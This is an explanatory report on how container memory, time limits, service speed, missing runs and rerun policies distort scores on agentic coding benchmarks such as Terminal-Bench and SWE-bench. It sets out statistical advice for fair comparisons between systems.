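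Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a task from Terminal-Bench, the benchmark of command-line work. The agent must fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing several large Python packages, and in a small container the installation runs out of memory before the agent has written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves using Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. Container size can therefore determine which AI model does better on this task.

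More processor cores don't always help. In another task, the software build ran so many parallel jobs that it ran out of memory, and the developer Z.ai fixed this by limiting the cores visible to the container. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Z.ai's repairs to the environments raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9% with no change to the instructions.

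Slow networks and busy services matter mainly when there is a time limit. Suppose an agent has 15 minutes, spends 100 seconds running commands and needs to write 60,000 tokens. It finishes with 50 seconds to spare if the service produces 80 tokens per second, but runs out of time at 60 tokens per second. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) reports two causes of such delays, both found in logs. The model service sometimes responded slowly or needed retries, and several attempts on one machine shared its network connection, which slowed the downloads that nearly every task needs.

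### Anthropic's six memory and processor settings

Anthropic began its experiment after its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of its tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic had set each task's recommended resources as both the guaranteed amount and the hard limit, whereas the leaderboard's provider let containers temporarily exceed them.

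To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the benchmark at six settings, from strict enforcement (1x) to no cap, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks.

| Setting | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x, strict | 5.8% | |
| 3x headroom | 2.1% | about 2 points higher (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

From 1x to 3x, infrastructure errors fell by 3.7 points, but the success rate changed only within the noise. Anthropic explains that most of the attempts that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway. Up to 3x, extra headroom mainly removed spurious failures.

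Above 3x, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4 points. Preventing crashes can explain at most 1.6 points of that gain. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that work only with plenty of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites. A benchmark with no cap therefore tests something different from one with a strict limit, which favours agents that write lean code.

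The total gain of 6 points is well supported, but the threshold at 3x is less certain. A 2-point difference with a p-value of 0.40 implies a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the true gain from 1x to 3x could be as high as 6 points. The later gain of almost 4 points is only about 1.7 standard errors. The explanation for the change at 3x is based more on what Anthropic saw in individual attempts than on the scores.

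Anthropic also varied the memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each. Scores rose steadily with memory but were only 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory, which makes sense because these tasks need less of it. If the attempts were about as noisy as those of the stronger systems in the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the standard error of this difference would be 0.7 to 0.9 points, so the effect is probably real.

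Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed allocation and a separate, higher hard limit for every task, chosen so that scores at the two levels are within noise of each other. That test is too easy to pass with a small experiment, because almost any difference is within noise. It would be better to set the largest acceptable shift, such as 1 point, and run enough attempts to rule out a larger one. Until benchmarks standardise these settings, Anthropic advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the two configurations are documented and matched.

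### Limits that affect some models more than others

Tight limits harm a comparison mainly when they lower some scores more than others. Gupta and colleagues tested whether they do by running 13 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same scaffold, five times with the benchmark's memory and time limits and five times without them.

| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 points |
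| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.7% | 74.2% | 9.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.6% | 66.3% | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.6% | 43.4% | 1.8 |

Gupta and colleagues summarise the gain from removing the limits as 5 to 10 points, but it ranged from 0.7 to 11.9 points across the 13 models. Gemini 3 Flash was about a point ahead of GPT-5.2 with the limits and 8 points behind without them. Chance probably exaggerates this change, since the pair is one of the most striking in the data. Most of the improvement came from a handful of tasks that repeatedly timed out under the limits, and Gupta and colleagues name five of them. Solving five tasks every time instead of never would add 5.6 points on an 89-task benchmark.

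This experiment removed both limits at once, so it can't separate the effect of memory from that of time. Buchanan and colleagues changed only the time limit. With GPT-5.4 and the normal time limits, OpenAI's coding product Codex scored about 20 points higher than Terminus-2, a simple scaffold built for the benchmark. When agents had up to 32 times as long, most of that gap closed, and with GPT-5.4 mini a gap of 30 points shrank to 5. Much of Codex's lead came from its speed, so a slow service would lower Terminus-2's score more than Codex's, even if both used the same service at the same moment.

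### Terminal-Bench's recalibration

The contributors who wrote the tasks for Terminal-Bench 2.0 based the resource limits on their own usage. In May 2026 the maintainers released version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Eight of the 28 had limits too low for at least one valid solution to finish consistently (Terminal-Bench, 2026). According to Buchanan and colleagues, the maintainers generally aimed to provide at least 1.5 times the resources that the reference solution and the grading program had needed. This makes a task feasible, but an agent that takes a less efficient route may still run out.

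Version 4.0, released in August 2026, went further. Following Anthropic's method, the Terminal-Bench team ran the tasks with a large amount of headroom and then looked for settings that didn't affect the final scores. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. The remaining errors are mostly refusals and responses that exceed the limit on output tokens. The team also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, including two that all the latest models always solved and two with public solutions.

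A long time limit makes scores less sensitive to the speed of the service, but it also removes the advantage fast agents have, so a buyer who cares about speed needs to see the times separately.

Scores from different versions of Terminal-Bench aren't comparable. On version 3.0, Terminal-Bench reported 34.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 33.8% for Claude Fable 5. On version 4.0, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page lists Sol at 37.3% and Fable 5 at 44.5%. The tasks changed along with the resources, so these figures don't show how much of the shift came from the new limits. The maintainers now use the version number to make such changes visible. They raise the first number when they change the agent's environment, including its memory or time, and old attempts must then be rerun. They raise the second number when they change the grading, since they can regrade the saved work.

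### When runs have no score

Infrastructure failures can also leave a run with no score. In their analysis of why agents failed, Buchanan and colleagues had to discard about 27% of recorded attempts because of such errors. If two systems lose different numbers of runs, or lose them on different tasks, comparing their remaining scores can be misleading.

*AgentBetta* (Babu, 2026) describes an agent that starts with few tools and little context and adds more when a check fails. Babu compared it with Reflexion, which comments on its failed attempts before trying again, by running each system three times on 40 GAIA questions. Of the 120 intended runs per system, 5 of AgentBetta's and 55 of Reflexion's could not be scored. AgentBetta succeeded in 31 of its 115 scored runs and Reflexion in 25 of its 65.

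If a system has N intended runs, s successes and m missing results, its score on all N runs must lie between s/N and (s + m)/N. In the best case for AgentBetta, all its missing runs would have succeeded and all of Reflexion's would have failed. The worst case is the reverse.

| Treatment of missing runs | AgentBetta | Reflexion | AgentBetta's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out | 27.0% | 38.5% | −11.5 points |
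| Count as failures | 25.8% | 20.8% | +5.0 |
| Best case for AgentBetta | 30.0% | 20.8% | +9.2 |
| Worst case for AgentBetta | 25.8% | 66.7% | −40.8 |

The first two rows use common ways to report results, but they put different systems ahead. The bounds are 50 points apart because 60 results are missing out of 120 per system, and they don't yet account for chance or the choice of questions.

The extreme cases are unlikely. Suppose instead that AgentBetta's missing runs would have succeeded as often as its scored ones. Reflexion would then be ahead if more than about 13% of its own missing runs had succeeded. Reflexion's scored runs succeeded 38% of the time, so it would probably be ahead if a random outage caused the losses. The case for Reflexion is much weaker if the missing runs were on harder questions.

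There is some evidence of the second. At least eight of Reflexion's runs went unscored because the agent had used up the allowance of calls it shared with the model that graded its answers. As with other exhausted budgets, the questions were probably hard, so leaving out these runs probably overstates Reflexion's performance. Babu recommends separate allowances in future. On the questions for which both systems had at least one score, Reflexion led by 4.4 points, with an interval from 15.4 points ahead to 5.7 behind. Babu treats this result as exploratory.

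Scores are also harder to compare when some tasks were never run. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, based on 477 of the 500 tasks, because the other 23 could not run on OpenAI's infrastructure. The announcement also gives the score with those 23 counted as failures, which is 52.1%. Counting them as successes would give 56.7%. This 4.6-point range is wider than many leads on the leaderboard.

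Scoring the 23 tasks as failures isn't necessarily fairer than omitting them. Gupta and colleagues found that two of them, both from the astronomy library Astropy, fail even when the agent's change is correct, because of faults in the setup. But omitting them makes scores less comparable when another developer uses a different set of tasks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI also used 477 tasks for o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and all 500 for later models, while Epoch AI uses 484 for its own SWE-bench scores. Two systems should be compared on the tasks that worked for both, which is possible here because OpenAI published the names of the 23. However, developers should drop a task only if its environment is broken, not because one agent's attempt crashed.

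### Which failures belong to the agent

An agent's score should reflect its own failures but not those outside its control. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents speed up programs, excludes runs interrupted by model-service failures but scores runs in which the agent ran out of memory. *InfraDev* (2026), another benchmark, gives zero to missing or empty code changes, since dropping them would reward models that give up. It excludes faults in the test software and counts them separately.

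| Event | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The agent exceeds a stated memory limit | Score what it left behind |
| It submits nothing, or something unusable | Count as a failure |
| The model refuses the task | Count as a failure |
| The container doesn't start, or the machine crashes | Rerun |
| The model service is still down after the normal retries | Rerun |
| The grading program crashes | Regrade the saved work |

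Time-outs are harder to classify, because a slow service may have used up the time. The agent's work should still be graded either way, because 11.8% of the timed-out attempts that reached grading in Buchanan and colleagues' data had passed. A time limit that excludes waiting for the service, like the one in Inspect, avoids most of this problem.

Whether a memory failure is the agent's fault also depends on what the benchmark is meant to test. If the memory limit is a deliberate part of the task and the agent can find out what it is, exceeding it is the agent's mistake. If the limit was an accident of one team's machines, as it was for Anthropic, the team should fix the machines and rerun both systems.

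Gupta and colleagues avoid all these judgements by counting every failure, whatever its cause. This prevents a team from improving its score by explaining away failures, but it penalises whichever system happened to have more infrastructure failures. The rule works well when these failures are rare. When they aren't, researchers should publish the score under both rules.

### Reruns that favour neither system

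Reruns can also bias a score. Suppose an agent succeeds in half its attempts, and its developers look through the failures and find a plausible excuse for a tenth of them. If they rerun only those, the expected score rises from 50% to 52.5%, because some failures get a second chance while no successes are rerun.

Rerunning only the interrupted attempts can still distort the score if long attempts are interrupted more often. Suppose an agent takes a quick route half the time, with a 20% chance of success, and a thorough route the other half, with an 80% chance. Its true success rate is 50%. If a faulty connection interrupts half the thorough attempts and none of the quick ones, rerunning until an attempt finishes gives a score of 40%, as does leaving out the interrupted attempts, because too many of the finished attempts are quick ones. Resuming from the last saved state avoids this bias,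 as does fixing the connection and repeating the whole experiment.

These rules prevent most of the problems:

1. Before the first run, list the errors that justify a rerun. It should be possible to recognise them from the logs without knowing the grade.
2. Apply the list to successful attempts as well. If a very slow service justifies a rerun, it does so even when the agent succeeded.
3. Use the same configuration, and the same rule for both systems. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) did this in all its experimental conditions after service failures and container crashes.
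4. Start from a clean container. *Scientific Agents* warns that its reused containers could have kept installed packages and temporary files from earlier runs, which would save a later run time.
5. Set the same maximum number of reruns for both systems. Report any results still missing after that, with best-case and worst-case bounds.
6. Publish the number of reruns for each system, and keep the original records.

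Epoch AI's practice shows why the third rule matters. It normally publishes a score only once no errors remain. In its comparison of companies that serve open models, however, it retried each question up to three times and then counted any remaining error as a failure, because reliability was part of what it was measuring. Both approaches are reasonable, but scores from one shouldn't be compared with scores from the other.

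### Alternating the two systems

Babu's missing runs also show the danger of running one system after the other. AgentBetta averaged 4.5 model calls per question and lost 4% of its runs. Reflexion averaged 6.5 calls, so if each call had the same small chance of failing, it should have lost about 6% of its runs instead of 46%. The shared allowance explains some of the difference, but a long outage that happened to occur during Reflexion's runs may explain more.

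Smaller changes in the service are harder to notice. Anthropic has seen pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the service is slower when traffic is heavy, though it has not measured the effect. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast agents operate a computer, warns that its times reflect conditions on the day of the run and that providers can later change how fast their services run.

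Repeating the runs doesn't help if they all take place in the same session. Suppose the conditions on a given day shift a system's score with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the score of a single run varies by 1.5 points for other reasons. With nine runs of each system, the standard error of the difference is:

| Schedule | Standard error |
|---|---|
| All of A's runs on one day, all of B's on another | 1.6 points |
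| Eighteen different days, nine for each system | 0.85 |
| Nine days, with one run of each system per day | 0.7 |

Anthropic advises running on several days, which removes most of the day-to-day noise from the comparison. Running both systems on the same days removes the rest, because a bad day lowers both scores and cancels out of the difference. The most thorough method is to alternate the systems task by task on identical machines, choosing at random which goes first. If both run at once, they need separate machines and separate rate limits, or they will slow each other down.

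The cancellation is only partial if one system is affected more than the other, as a slow scaffold is near a time limit. Researchers should therefore record the time, response speed and number of retries for every attempt, so they can check whether one system lost more attempts at busy hours.

Leaderboards can't alternate between systems because new models arrive months apart, but they can rerun one older system alongside each new one. If the older system's score has moved by more than chance would explain, the machines or the tasks have probably changed. The older system need not be expensive to run, since Snorkel AI's page lists a cost of about $100 for GPT-6 Luna's entire Terminal-Bench 4.0 evaluation. However, the rerun will reveal a slowdown in the new system's model service only if both systems use that service.
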